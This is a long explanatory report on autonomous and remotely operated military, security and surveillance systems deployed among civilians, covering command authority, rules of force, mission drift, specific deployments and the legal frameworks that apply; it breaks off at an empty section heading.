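# Autonomous Military and Security Systems in Civilian Areas: Command, Rules of Force and Mission Drift

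## What are these systems, and what do they do among civilians?

Autonomous military and security systems are machines that do part of the work of a soldier, police officer or guard with little human direction while they run. Some only watch, others recommend what people should do next, and a few can fire a weapon. Public debate about them mostly concerns war between armies, but armed forces, police and private guards also use automated systems where people live, to watch perimeters, recommend targets and send patrols to incidents. In those places, it matters a good deal who commands the system, which rules apply to the use of force, and whether the system is still used for its original task.

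### One person walks towards a checkpoint

A hypothetical checkpoint helps distinguish the parts of these systems. An army unit guards a road into an inhabited district, with flats and a school on one side and a market behind. It has painted a line across the road and put up a mast with cameras and a small radar, a loudspeaker, and a machine gun on a motorised mount. A supervisor, who watches the automated system and can approve, stop or override its actions, sits in a room nearby. At dusk, a man in a heavy coat walks towards the line, faster than the people around him.

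1. Detection. The radar and a heat-sensitive camera register something warm that moves towards the line.
2. Classification. Software compares its shape and gait with stored patterns and labels it an adult on foot, carrying an object.
3. Warning. The loudspeaker plays an order to stop, in two languages. The man keeps walking. He may mean harm. He may also be deaf, or have headphones on.
4. Recommendation. Software combines his speed, his direction and his failure to stop, draws a red box around him on the screen and proposes a response: send two soldiers to meet him, say, or shoot.
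5. Authorisation. Someone with the power to permit force permits it or refuses.
6. Force. A soldier or the mounted gun fires, or nobody does.

Soldiers call the wartime version of this sequence the kill chain. The magazine Outlook India says it runs from finding and tracking a target, through choosing a means of attack, to assessing the result. That description does not include a warning, which is nearly essential for a guard working among civilians.

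### Four kinds of system

A sensor that only watches does the first step and perhaps the second. It cannot hurt anyone by itself, but its mistakes affect the later steps. If the camera software labels an umbrella as a rifle, everyone who acts later starts from a false report of a rifle.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets, tasks or movements to people who decide. At the checkpoint, it produces the red box and the proposal. Outlook India reports that Israel describes its military's data-processing tools in roughly these terms, saying that the software helps analysts cross-reference information, analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike.

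A person aims and fires a remotely operated weapon from a distance. The supervisor at the checkpoint, for example, might turn the gun with a joystick and pull the trigger from the control room. Software can help to track the target, or even do much of the steering, without changing the category. Ukraine's defence ministry says its newer interceptor drones fly much of the interception on their own, but only after an operator has selected the incoming drone and given the command to engage.

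An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and applies force to targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, describes how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure heat, movement, shape, speed or some other signal, and the system applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of the things it should attack. These weapons don't require artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts landmines as simple autonomous weapons. A drone that can steer itself or stay locked on a target that a person chose is an autonomous weapon only if it also selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

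Suppose that at dusk the supervisor switches the gun to automatic, with a profile that covers any warm, person-sized object that crosses the line after a warning. Twenty minutes later the man in the coat crosses it and the gun fires. Nobody made a decision about this man in particular, although someone chose the profile, the place and the hours. The ICRC's explainer, *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, says that the person who activates such a weapon does not know specifically whom or what it will strike, nor precisely when or where.

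A case from the war in Ukraine shows how hard it can be to tell from outside which category a system belongs to. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India, summarising an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that operators directed the drone towards the station and that onboard software then picked the exact object to hit, probably the propane tanks. This account is based on recovered hardware and software examined by Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. The drone was also a weapon used to attack in a war, which is very different from a system used to guard a site.

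### Human in, on and out of the loop

People usually classify these weapons by where a human stands relative to "the loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in force. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the common definitions, which go back to *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report. With a human in the loop, the machine can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the machine does both by itself while an operator supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, the machine receives no human input once it is running.

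If the supervisor at the checkpoint does nothing, perhaps because she is watching another screen or the video link has frozen, a gun with a human in the loop will not fire, but one with a human on the loop will. For this reason, the definition of an autonomous weapon system includes supervised systems as well as unsupervised ones. *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), points out that the US directive on these weapons also includes both.

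Whether a human is "in the loop" or "on the loop" depends partly on which task the loop is taken to cover. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, uses the example of a radar-guided missile. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and launches the missile, which flies to the area, finds the aircraft with its own radar and steers into it. A human is in the loop if it covers the decision to launch, but not if it covers only the guidance. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, makes the same point with adaptive cruise control in a car. The driver is in the loop for driving as a whole, but on the loop for keeping a distance from the car ahead. Similarly, an army spokesman could truthfully say that the checkpoint gun has a human in the loop because an officer switches it on each evening.

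DiNapoli's other complaint, which is more serious for anyone who lives near such a gun, is that the labels set no standard for how well the human does the job. A supervisor who studies the man's hands for ten seconds and one who clicks "approve" by reflex both count as "in the loop". DiNapoli would drop the labels and ask how, and how far, people keep control over the whole system, including the stages before anyone switches it on. That seems like the right test, though it is much harder to reduce to a label.

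The same hardware can also change category from one day to the next. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes how the American company Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets on their own and coordinate attacks in groups. Anduril has marketed them with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must make the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. The Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, may have changed in the opposite direction. A 2021 UN report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator carries out its strikes. Just Security concludes that whether a weapon is autonomous depends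 partly on its capabilities and partly on whether someone chooses to let it act on its own.

Diplomats have leaned towards defining these weapons by capability. In September 2026 a group of government experts in Geneva agreed a working description of lethal autonomous weapons. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, the chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. By that test the checkpoint gun would seem to count even on nights when a soldier approves every shot. The chair also said that naming only a class of targets, and leaving the system to find its members, does not exempt the system from the description. "Anyone who crosses the line after a warning" is such a class. The description is not yet binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that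 in November states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument and did not agree that it must be a treaty.

Both approaches are useful. An investigator needs to know which mode the gun was in to find out why it shot a man on a particular evening. A resident who wonders what the gun might do next year needs to know what it is capable of, because a commander can change the mode with a setting and an order.

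### Orders and their limits

That order has to come from somebody with command authority, the legal power to give orders to a force, set its limits and stop it. The supervisor can halt the gun tonight with her stop button, but she cannot decide that it should stay off during school hours. More than one person may think they have that authority. *The Murky Edges of Mootwah*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes some ambiguity in American operations short of war during the 1990s, when US officers kept "combatant command" of their troops while a foreign peacekeeping commander might hold "operational control". Those troops could ask which commander to obey, whereas an automated gun follows whatever settings someone last gave it. This comparison is an inference, since the article was not about automated weapons.

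Rules of engagement are orders that tell a military force when, where and how it may use force. They can set the human's role as firmly as engineering can. In 2021 the US Department of Defense said that its rules of engagement for small uncrewed aircraft still required a human in the loop, and DiNapoli quotes a colonel from its counter-drone office who told reporters that the military had no authority to remove the human. Under US doctrine of the 1990s, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, such rules were expected to be more restrictive in operations short of war and to "change frequently during operations". At the checkpoint, each change would require someone to brief the soldiers and update the software, and the two could easily end up with different rules.

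A mandate is the set of tasks, the area and the duration that an authority approved for a deployment. The checkpoint's mandate might be to search vehicles for weapons on one road for ninety days. Mission drift, also called mission creep, is the growth of a deployment's tasks, area, duration or use of force beyond its mandate. Somalia is a common example. American troops went there in 1992 to protect deliveries of aid, a task that President George H.W. Bush called a "limited objective". *Mission Creep* (2025) recounts that within months they were hunting the warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid, and in 1993 they fought a battle in the streets of Mogadishu. The hunt took place under a broadened UN mandate, so drift can occur without disobedience. It is therefore best measured against the mandate with which a deployment began.

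Somalia involved no automated guards, so applying its lessons to them is inference. Adam Siegel, who sorted mission creep into types in 1998, used "task accretion" for the buildup of tasks that a force needs to reach its original goal, according to The Week's *5 signs your 'limited' Iraq intervention is spiraling out of control*. At the checkpoint, for example, people with something to hide might start to avoid the road, so the unit would point a camera down the alley beside it and then want another at the far end.

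### Why inhabited places are harder than battlefields

Armies have so far used autonomous weapons mostly where these difficulties are small. According to the ICRC, the usual targets are missiles, radars and warships. Most of the systems operate where no civilians are present, or behind barriers that keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human operator who watches in real time and can intervene. The ICRC sees pressure to loosen these limits. Several of them no longer hold when the systems are used in an inhabited district.

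Because most people in civilian areas are no threat, even software that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 3,000 people pass a checkpoint each day and its software wrongly marks one harmless person in a thousand as an attacker. That makes three false alarms a day, or 1,095 a year. If one real attacker comes that year and the software detects him, the supervisor will have seen 1,096 alarms, only one of them correct. These figures are invented, but the result would be similar wherever attackers are rare. The problem is smaller for a gun that protects a warship, because few harmless objects fly at a ship at the speed of a missile.

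The people at the checkpoint also have a right to be there. A commander cannot keep residents out of their own street as he could fence off a minefield or a missile battery, and crossing a painted line does not make someone an enemy. The ICRC warns that even in war, attacks on people with these weapons are especially difficult to keep lawful, because a person's status and protection can change quickly before a strike. A target profile for people has to allow for someone surrendering during the attack, which a profile for a warship does not.

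Finally, the force often has a policing task. Soldiers in battle may attack enemy fighters because of who they are, while police may kill only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. At a checkpoint in a district under army guard, it can be unclear which body of law applies. Much of the expert writing deals only with the battlefield, and the ICRC's paper expressly excludes law enforcement. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) includes it, on the grounds that states can be expected to use these weapons in policing as well as in war and that human rights law applies in both.

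### Three ways to fail

The checkpoint can go wrong by using force wrongly, as it does if the man in the coat is killed and turns out to have been deaf. The fault may lie with the camera, the profile, the supervisor or the rule she applied.

These systems can also go wrong when the line of command is unclear. The head teacher had asked for the gun to be off until the evening classes ended. The police chief agreed with her, the army captain thought the police chief had no say, and the contractor who maintained the software was waiting for a written order from either the chief or the captain.

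The deployment can also grow beyond its mandate, even if nobody is shot. After a year, the ninety-day deployment may still be in place, with cameras that now cover the market, software that searches for a new list of faces, and a second gun at the school gate.

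## Where do armed or automated systems already guard civilian areas?

Parts of that imaginary checkpoint already exist. Israeli soldiers fire machine guns by remote control along the edge of Gaza, and camera towers detect people on foot near the US-Mexico border. According to the best accounts of how the guns aimed at people work, a soldier decides when to fire, so "autonomous", as reporters often call them, is mostly the wrong word. The most autonomous gun is an air-defence weapon in Baghdad that targets rockets and drones.

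Six deployments compare as follows. "None reported" is weaker than "none", since armies seldom publish records of what their guns hit.

| System | What the machine does alone | Who authorises force | Who is within range | Recorded harm | Change of role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun towers, Gaza fence | Senses movement, relays images | Soldiers, from a control room | Farmers, protesters | Many people shot near the fence, the towers' share unclear | Plan in 2024 for dozens in the West Bank |
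| Launcher, Hebron checkpoint | Probably helps to find and track targets | Soldiers in a guard tower | Residents of a busy street | Fear; no injuries reported | Began as a trial; similar guns at a refugee camp |
| SGR-A1 sentry gun, Korea | Watches and detects | A soldier, if the maker is right | Almost no civilians | None reported | None reported |
| C-RAM guns, Baghdad | Radar directs the gun at incoming fire | Operator can probably intervene | People across a dense city | Casualties in rocket attacks, none traced to the gun | Now also shoots at drones |
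| Surveillance towers, US borders | Detect and follow people and vehicles | No weapon; agents respond | Border towns, soon a coastal city | Loss of privacy | Number due to nearly triple by 2034 |
| Crane-mounted guns, Gaza ceasefire line | Not established | Remote operators, for some | Much of Gaza City | Deaths and injuries that investigators attribute to them | A temporary line has hardened and moved |

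### Gun towers on the Gaza fence

Israel's army has kept remotely operated machine guns on the Gaza fence since about 2008. The guns, developed by the Israeli arms company Rafael, appear in reports as Sentry Tech, See-Shoot or Roeh-Yoreh, Hebrew for "sees, fires". Each gun sits in an armoured shelter on a tower about 15 feet (4.6 metres) tall, according to StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008). The operators, mostly female soldiers, work at a central location. When an intruder appears, an operator opens the shelter, brings out the gun and looks through its camera, which has night vision and zoom.

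The security writer Schneier (2007), in *Robotic Guns*, quoted an account in which the guns also receive data from ground sensors and aircraft, and somebody verifies and authorises a target before the operator presses the button. It is unclear who gives this authorisation. Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* also describes observers activating the guns from a command centre. In Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016), a reporter for the American broadcaster NPR describes a windowless room she saw at Nahal Oz, a small base beside the border, where soldiers watch live video around the clock and control a camera and machine gun a couple of miles away.

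These weapons are remotely operated, but India TV called them "automated gun stations", and Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank, report says* uses "automated" in the headline and "remote-controlled" in the text. After a wrongful shooting, a family that believed the mistaken headline might ask about a software fault, when it should ask who fired the weapon and who authorised the shot.

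People work and protest within range of the fence. ACLED (2025), a group that collects data on armed conflict, counted more than 180 incidents before October 2023 in which Israeli forces fired on farmers and other civilians near the buffer zone, many of whom were going about their daily routine. More than a dozen people reportedly died. Separately, Israeli snipers killed over 200 demonstrators there in 2018 and 2019. These figures show how dangerous the area was but not how many people the towers shot, because the snipers were soldiers with rifles and ACLED's count covers fire by Israeli forces in general.

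On 7 October 2023 the towers failed at their main task. Israeli Army Radio, as relayed by Middle East Eye, said that Hamas used drones to hit the guns early in the assault and easily disabled them, which let fighters cross into Israel. The Hebrew i24NEWS article *מכ"ם במקום מצלמה, רשת במקום גדר* reports that Hamas knew where the fixed cameras stood and shot at them. It adds that the soldiers on watch saw the attack, but their reports went up a slow chain of command and the troops who could respond were far away. An autonomous gun on the same tower would presumably have been just as easy to bomb, although no such gun stood there.

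Even after the failure, the army planned to place dozens of the systems at settlement entrances and other control points in the West Bank, according to a 2024 Army Radio report. A reconnaissance unit would operate them. Production had begun, and the first towers were to go to high-risk sites. Until then, the army had used the system only in Gaza. The plan would put a gun designed for a border fence beside roads that residents use, to prevent attacks on settlements. The report is evidence that the army intended to change the system's role, but weaker evidence that any gun is now working in the West Bank.

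The Jerusalem Post's *Military begins installing new technology, infrastructure along Gaza border* reports that the army has also started to upgrade the fence itself, which attackers breached in dozens of places. Israel Aerospace Industries, another arms company, is promoting a mobile replacement for fixed towers. According to the company, as reported by i24NEWS, a commander marks areas on a tablet and the system sends out drones and vehicles automatically, requesting an operator's permission only after making a final identification. If the seller's claims are accurate, a person would still authorise each shot, but software would do nearly everything before it, and the operator would see only the end of the sequence.

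### A launcher over a street in Hebron

In September 2022 Israeli forces installed a remotely controlled launcher at a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians* (2022) reports that the device came from the Israeli company Smart Shooter and could fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. Palestinians and many Israeli settlers live on the street. Vice describes the installation as a pilot programme for dispersing crowds at a site where demonstrators and soldiers had clashed.

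The army said that it was "examining the possibility" of using remote systems for approved methods of crowd dispersal and that this did not include live fire by remote control. AURDIP's *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*, a copy of a report by the newspaper Haaretz, contrasts the device with the system in Gaza, which does fire live ammunition. The army's promise covers what it will load and permit, and gives little information about what the hardware could do. Smart Shooter also sells a remote weapon station, the Smash Hopper, that holds an assault rifle. Lappin's *Smart Shooter announces lightweight remote weapon station* reports that the company advertises automated target detection and "one shot – one hit capability". Whether the Hebron launcher had the same software is uncertain, and the hit rate is the company's own slogan.

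Coverage of Israel's robotic guns in the West Bank has blurred the difference between detecting a target and deciding to shoot. OECD's *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint* (2022), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, describes a system that "autonomously tracks and fires" at targets. It also lists tear gas among the things this "machine gun" shoots, which is a reason to doubt the description. Reporters who went to look found soldiers controlling the fire. Ynetnews' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* describes soldiers in a guard tower who fire at selected targets at the touch of a button.

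The 2022 reports record fear among residents but no injuries from the launcher. Issa Amro, a Palestinian activist in Hebron, told reporters that people worried the device could be misused or hacked and that nobody would be held accountable. He said they also resented being test subjects for Israeli companies. That complaint applies whether or not the device is autonomous, and the army's phrase "examining the possibility" lends it some support. By 6 October photographers had found two robotic guns on a guard tower at the Aroub refugee camp, also in the West Bank. The army declined to comment on plans for other places, so residents could not know whether the trial was limited to certain places or had an end date.

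### A sentry gun on an almost empty border

South Korea's SGR-A1 is probably the best-known "killer robot" that guards a fixed line. Samsung Techwin developed it with Korea University, and the first guns went to the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, which is about 150 miles (240 kilometres) long, as early as 2010, according to SlashGear's *Everything We Know About Samsung's Machine Gun Robots*. Each unit cost around $200,000 during development and was meant to assist human guards and eventually replace them.

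SlashGear calls the gun an "autonomous sentry", but its maker rejects that description. In 2010, a company spokesman responded to an article in *Popular Science* by saying that the robots could watch automatically but could not automatically fire at the objects or people they detected. The denial directly addresses the disputed function, although a company has reasons both to play down such a feature and to promote it to military buyers, and the gun may have changed since then. People who call it autonomous may be confusing its automatic surveillance with automatic fire.

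Threats are much easier to distinguish from civilians here than in Hebron. Almost no civilians live in the zone, and a person who walks towards the South Korean line is more likely to be a soldier or an infiltrator than a civilian on an ordinary errand. Even there, a defector might approach with his hands up. On Shuhada Street, nearly everyone who approaches the checkpoint has an ordinary reason to be there. A good record in Korea would therefore be weak evidence that such a gun would be safe in Hebron.

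### Anti-rocket guns over Baghdad

The US military brought in C-RAM ("counter rocket, artillery and mortar") to protect Baghdad's Green Zone, a fortified district that became a large American base, from rockets and mortar shells. C-RAM is a land version of the radar-controlled Phalanx gun that navies use against missiles. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2012) dates the first one in Iraq to late 2006. UK Defence Journal says summer 2004, which looks too early because WordDisk's *Centurion C RAM* says the manufacturer, Raytheon, first tested the system in November 2004.

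C-RAM's radar tracks an incoming shell, and its gun fires about 75 explosive rounds a second at it. The ICRC says that air-defence weapons generally have an operator who watches and can intervene, and this is probably true of C-RAM too. But a mortar shell lands so soon after the radar detects it that the operator can do little more than block the gun or let it fire. Of all the guns in this group, C-RAM comes closest to an autonomous weapon system. Its targets are also the easiest to tell from civilians, because a mortar shell looks nothing like a person on radar.

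Rounds that miss a rocket over a city can endanger civilians when they fall, so the designers made each one destroy itself after a set distance, which WordDisk puts at 2,300 metres. The War Zone's *Centurion’s Roaring Whips Of Exploding Shells Are Still Engaging Rockets* explains that without this feature, the shells could wreck a city block miles away. StrategyPage says the fragments are generally too small to injure anyone by the time they reach the ground. That is plausible, but it describes only the typical fragment, and StrategyPage gives no count of injuries in Baghdad.

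StrategyPage reports that C-RAM knocked down 70 to 80 per cent of the rockets and shells fired within its range. The gun's noise also warned people outdoors to take cover. During an attack in November 2020, when the guns were firing, a young girl died and five civilians were injured, according to a post by the journalist Steven Nabil that The War Zone reproduces. Nabil attributed the casualties to the rocket attack, but his short post is not enough to establish whether falling debris from the defence caused any of them.

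C-RAM's list of targets has since grown. In March 2026 the gun shot down at least one Iranian-made Shahed drone during an attack on the US embassy in Baghdad, according to social media posts collected by SOFX. Army Recognition, a defence news site, praises the gun's precision and low risk to bystanders in the "dense urban environment", but gives no figures for harm on the ground. The change is modest, because the gun still protects the same district from incoming weapons. But a drone, unlike a mortar shell, can resemble a small aircraft, so the operator's chance to block the gun from firing matters more than it did in 2006.

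### Towers and robots without guns

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs what are officially called autonomous surveillance towers on the US-Mexico border. The name is fairly accurate, because the towers detect and follow people or vehicles without anyone steering their cameras. NewsNation's *High-tech camera towers assist Border Patrol in tracking migrants* describes how the towers send live video to Border Patrol agents, who respond when someone crosses. CBP told a newspaper that the technology "automates surveillance" and frees agents for enforcement and humanitarian work, Government Technology reports. The towers are unarmed, so any force comes from the agents, but the towers influence where the agents go and whom they expect to find.

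The number of towers is growing quickly, although the counts are uncertain. Axios' *U.S. deploys AI in "virtual border wall"* (2023) put the total on the southern border at about 300, using a map by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. By 26 January 2026 the EFF map had 585, but some of the increase may come from researchers finding older towers rather than from new construction. According to EFF's summary of a report by the Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress, the government has 830 towers along US borders and plans 2,300 by 2034, at a cost of about $1 billion.

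Contracts suggest that the expansion is already under way. Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers* reports that Anduril, the maker of the Altius drones, received $363 million for more than 200 longer-range towers and has delivered over 40 of them. CBP had already deployed more than 350 of the company's standard towers. CBP's commissioner, Rodney Scott, told Congress that four suppliers had passed an "autonomy test", according to FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border*. Passing a test with that name does not show how often the systems make errors, which people in front of the cameras would want to know.

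Many of the new systems will be in remote areas. CBP plans to use towers and ground sensors instead of a wall along roughly 535 miles (861 kilometres) of rugged terrain, Fortune (2026) reports. Elsewhere, the cameras cover places where people live, including towns, school playgrounds and backyards, according to EFF. EFF campaigns against the towers, so its wording calls for some caution, but the towers' locations support its basic point, since roughly two dozen of them line the border in the San Diego area.

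San Clemente, a city on the Californian coast well north of the border, shows how the role can widen. CBP intends to put an Anduril tower on a ridge 1.5 miles inland, overlooking most of the city, and says the tower's purpose is to watch for activity at sea. City officials proposed an agreement that would forbid surveillance of neighbourhoods. CBP refused, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The agency said it would configure the tower to avoid scanning homes, but the tower could still track people in residential areas during "smuggling" events. That exception could be rare or routine, depending on what CBP counts as smuggling. CBP can also change the configuration by itself, whereas the city's proposal would have set a limit in advance.

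Some police forces and private guards use patrol robots for similar work on a smaller scale. The robots film along a route while a person elsewhere watches the images and decides whether to send someone. The robots are usually unarmed, although police in Dallas killed a gunman in 2016 with explosives carried by a remotely controlled robot. As with the towers, a false alarm can bring an armed person to the scene.

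### Cranes along the ceasefire line in Gaza

The line that has divided Gaza since the ceasefire of October 2025 is the hardest case to classify. Israeli troops withdrew to this "yellow line" under the agreement, keeping control of 53 per cent of the territory. Behind it they have put up cranes that carry cameras and machine guns. Gaza's government media office counts 23 cranes, according to The National's *Israeli surveillance cranes mounted with machineguns add to psychological pressure in Gaza* (2026). The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights' *Ongoing Genocide in Gaza* (2026) gives 23 locations and reports that some of the guns are operated remotely. Kobi Michael, an Israeli security researcher, told The National that the army needs height to see over the many demolished houses and to keep Hamas from rearming.

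The cranes overlook homes far from the line. Mahmoud Ayyad, who lives on the fifth floor of a block in Gaza City's Al Rimal neighbourhood, told The National that bullets had hit his walls more than once. His family no longer uses the living room or the bedroom that faces east. In June 2026, a shot from a crane-mounted gun hit a 12-year-old girl in the chest while she was in her tent, according to UNICEF's *Geneva Palais Briefing* (2026).

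A death that same month shows how uncertain the source of a single bullet can be. Khalil al-Masri was sitting with friends at a café in Al Rimal when a shot killed him. Local investigators told his family that the bullet most likely came from a crane, because no drone was overhead and they had found no gunfire nearby. The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights describes the source as unidentified and says the fire reportedly came from areas with both military positions and cranes. It also says he was hit in the head, while The National reports that he was hit in the chest. The army has not commented. A crane is a plausible source, but investigators inferred it by ruling out alternatives, and ordinary army positions have not been ruled out.

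None of this documents automated fire. In October 2025 the media office spoke of "electronic cranes" with remote sensing and targeting systems, as TRT World reported, but remotely operated guns have those too. The New Arab's *Civilians in Gaza reportedly under fire from 'killer cranes' deployed by Israel* (2026) quotes a Gaza journalist who says that the cranes fire "randomly and almost continuously", but a human operator or an automated system could fire that way. The available evidence supports remote operation of some guns and leaves the rest unclear. Automatic fire is possible, and a resident on the street could not distinguish it from remotely operated fire. Investigators of the Zaporizhzhia drone strike had wreckage to examine, but settling the question here would take orders, firing logs, testimony from operators or a captured gun.

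Present evidence that people are doing the shooting is much better than evidence that automated systems are, so blaming an algorithm for the deaths here would understate many people's responsibility. Ynetnews' *From rubble to trenches* describes a reservist at an outpost with his hands on a machine gun, and a deputy brigade commander who explained that some shots are probably drills or are meant to "wake up the area". TRT World describes footage of sniper posts, with soldiers firing towards homes and tents, and of metal towers with machine guns. Newsday carried a report that soldiers fire almost daily at people who cross the line or linger near it. An Israeli reservist told AP that he saw soldiers celebrate after they struck a vehicle near the line and killed everyone inside.

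The orders these soldiers follow are also in dispute. In June 2026, field commanders said troops had been told to use arrest procedures near the line instead of lethal fire, while the army said its rules had not changed (Green Shaulov, 2026, *Officers say Gaza firing rules softened near ceasefire line*). If the commanders are right, somebody also has to decide what the crane operators should do when a person approaches, since a gun on a crane can't carry out an arrest.

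The deployment has grown. The ceasefire agreement treated the line as temporary until Hamas disarmed and Israel withdrew further. Disarmament talks stalled, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ordered the army to expand its control to 70 per cent of Gaza. Ynetnews' *IDF warns Hamas racing to build FPV drone threat* reports that temporary defensive positions have become permanent outposts. Troops have since finished a ditch and earth bank along the southern part of the line, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF completes Yellow Line barrier in south Gaza*. The line has also moved several hundred metres towards the coast, where some 2 million Palestinians live in the remaining space. Political leaders and commanders made those decisions. The cranes may have made the larger area easier to hold, but there is no evidence so far that they caused the expansion.

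## Which rules on force apply to civilians at a perimeter?

Whether soldiers near Gaza's ceasefire line should shoot or arrest a person who approaches depends largely on which of two bodies of law covers the encounter. Conduct-of-hostilities rules, the part of the law of armed conflict that covers attacks, let soldiers target enemy fighters because of their status. Law-enforcement rules, which come from human rights law on policing, make killing a last resort. In 2012 the ICRC invited 22 practitioners and academics to Geneva to discuss when each set of rules applies. Gaggioli (2013) reports on their discussions in *The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts* and concedes that international law does not make entirely clear which set covers which situations in a war.

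### What each body of law permits

On the traditional reading of the conduct-of-hostilities rules, a soldier may kill an enemy fighter who is asleep. Four rules limit such attacks:

- Distinction. Attackers must tell fighters from civilians and aim only at fighters, although civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality. Soldiers may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain.
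- Precautions. Attackers must check who the target is, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and give a warning when circumstances allow.
- Presumption of civilian status. If soldiers are in doubt about who someone is, Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, requires them to treat the person as a civilian.

At a perimeter, where the guards recognise almost nobody, the presumption probably matters more than the other three.

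The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) is the standard statement of the law-enforcement rules. It is not a treaty, but human rights courts often cite it. Officers must try non-violent means first. They may fire at a person only if milder means would fail, and only to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a grave crime that threatens life, or to arrest or prevent the escape of someone who poses such a danger. They may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". They must identify themselves and give a clear warning, with time to obey it, unless doing so would put people at risk or be pointless.

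"Proportionality" means something different in law enforcement than in combat. A soldier in battle weighs harm to bystanders against military gain, without counting the enemy fighter's life. A police officer has to count the suspect's life as well. Knut Dörmann, who headed the ICRC's legal division, lists further differences in the foreword to Gaggioli's report. Conduct-of-hostilities rules tolerate more accidental deaths, do not require soldiers to use less lethal weapons where they can, and do not require an investigation whenever someone alleges an unlawful killing. Whether there is a duty to investigate may determine if the family of a man shot at a checkpoint ever finds out what happened.

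### Where each one applies

Outside armed conflict, only the law-enforcement rules apply. Under the United Nations principles, soldiers are law enforcement officials wherever they exercise police powers, and neither political instability nor any other emergency justifies departing from the principles. A government therefore cannot obtain looser rules by sending the army to a riot. Human rights law formally binds states, however, so a private guard at a warehouse mostly answers to ordinary criminal law on self-defence.

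In war, the rules on the conduct of hostilities and the rules on law enforcement may both be relevant in the same place. Fighters are often criminals under domestic law, and they may be in a crowd with rioters who are not fighters. Dörmann describes three views among lawyers. Some think the conduct-of-hostilities rules displace the law-enforcement rules because they are more specialised. Others think the law-enforcement rules prevail in civil wars because the rules on hostilities are too imprecise for those conflicts. A third group would look at the facts, such as how far away the fighting is, how violent the area is and how firmly the army controls it. The ICRC starts from the position that human rights law continues to apply during war.

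Choosing the rules according to how much control the army has over the area seems the most sensible approach for a perimeter. An army that has held a street for a year can usually arrest people there, whereas an army still fighting for it often can't. However, this approach requires a guard, who may be only nineteen, to judge how much control the army has and therefore which rules apply.

Occupying forces tend to do both policing and fighting. *Use of force during occupation* (2012) cites Iraq in 2003 and 2004, when military and police tasks overlapped, and concludes that both bodies of law can apply. On Shuhada Street in Hebron, policing rules would then apply to a resident who argues with a soldier, and conduct-of-hostilities rules to an organised armed attack. Peacekeepers generally work under policing standards unless they become a party to the fighting. Gaggioli notes that foreign troops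 invited by a government can do both jobs at once, keeping order with its consent while fighting its enemies.

### Planning so that nobody has to shoot

The European Court of Human Rights has applied the last-resort rule to the planning of an operation as well as to the shooting. Its 1995 judgment in *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* concerned three members of the IRA, an Irish republican armed group, whom British special forces killed in Gibraltar in March 1988. Superiors had told the soldiers that the three had planted a car bomb, that any of them could set it off by pressing a button, and that they would probably do so if challenged. When the suspects made sudden movements, the soldiers fired, hitting one man sixteen times. None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and the car contained no bomb.

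The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot. A mistaken belief can justify force if the person had good reasons for it at the time. But the court found against the United Kingdom, by ten votes to nine, because of how the authorities had run the operation. They had let the suspects into Gibraltar although they could have tried to arrest them at the border. They had also made too little allowance for the possibility that they were wrong. A bomb-disposal soldier had looked briefly at the outside of the car, seen an aerial out of place and reported a suspected car bomb. The soldiers who fired said they had understood this to mean there was definitely a bomb. They had also trained to keep shooting until a suspect was dead.

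The nine dissenting judges called this hindsight. In their view, an arrest at the border might have failed for lack of evidence and left the suspects free to try again, and planning for anything but the worst case would have been reckless. That is a fairly strong defence of the decision to let the three in, but a much weaker excuse for dropping the word "suspect" before the information reached the soldiers.

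*McCann* involved no automated system, so applying it to automation is an inference. Camera software might calculate a 60 per cent chance that a man is carrying a weapon but show the supervisor only a red box around him. The uncertainty would then be lost before it reached her, much as it was for the soldiers in *McCann*. If she shot him, she might be acting on an honest belief held for good reasons. A court that followed *McCann* would also ask who designed the screen, who set the threshold for a red box, and why she had only four seconds to decide.

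### From law to orders

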